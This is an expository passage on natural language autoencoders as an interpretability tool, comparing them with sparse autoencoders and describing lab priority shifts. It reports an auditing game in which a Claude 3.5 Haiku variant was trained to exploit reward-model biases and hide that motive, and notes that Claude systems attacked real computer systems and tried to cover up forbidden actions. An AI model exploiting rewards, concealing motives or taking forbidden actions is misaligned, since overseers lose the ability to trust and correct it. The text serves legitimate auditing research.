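An SAE's code needs interpreting even if every latent has one meaning, because somebody has to work out what that meaning is. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips this step by making the code a piece of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce h again. Training minimises

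‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. This is the first term of an SAE's loss. There is no sparsity penalty, but the description must be shorter than 500 tokens.

For a letter to a shop, the verbalizer's description might be that the text is a formal French complaint whose writer is about to ask for a refund. An SAE would have to represent this by combining latents from a fixed list, and would miss anything not covered by the list. But latents are easier to count across a million letters, because each has a fixed number, while two descriptions of the same thing may use different words.

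The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of texts, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far. After training on the summaries alone, the NLA explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstruction doesn't seem to rely on a code hidden in the wording.

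The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, when given a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and a claim that recurred over several tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although reconstruction improved. The descriptions became more informative by other measures, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 83% to 86%, so most of the performance came from the initial training on summaries.

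Descriptions can also steer a model. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description indicated that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually wrote "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present this as evidence that the description is causally linked to the output, as SAE latents sometimes are, and not as a better way to steer.

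The NLA has helped researchers make some discoveries that they could check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to search for training examples that might explain the behavior, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

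#### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs on a harder task: uncovering the hidden motive of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's developers had first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent questioned the model, used whatever tools it had, and wrote a report. The agent succeeded if it showed that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

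The win rates appear in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary published alongside the paper. Without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably improve the results in any condition. They revealed latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model, which the agent needed to find.

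This is evidence that a fixed dictionary can lack the one concept that matters, but the comparison isn't a clean test of text against sparsity. Although both tools learned from general data without the invented documents, only the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford study. In an earlier experiment, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents.

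The NLA had other limits. It lost in at least 85% of runs and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. An NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. Agents that could search the first-stage training data, which contained the invented documents, did well without access to the model's activations.

The sparse code also takes less computation. An SAE encodes an activation with one matrix multiplication, whereas an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each. In May 2026, Anthropic considered this impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. The two methods can also be used together. In one case, Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer to a problem, 491, even though a calculator had been rigged to return 492. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. A graph of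 SAE latents confirmed this, because latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was processing the problem.

### Changes of priority at two laboratories

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team said that over the preceding year it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models and towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe, using experiments to measure its progress.

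Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes what models do at other levels of abstraction.

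Lindsey gives several reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Claude and other systems have also misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving workable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. These reasons concern which kind of work to choose, and they don't include a new test of whether each sparse latent has a single meaning or controls a single behaviour.
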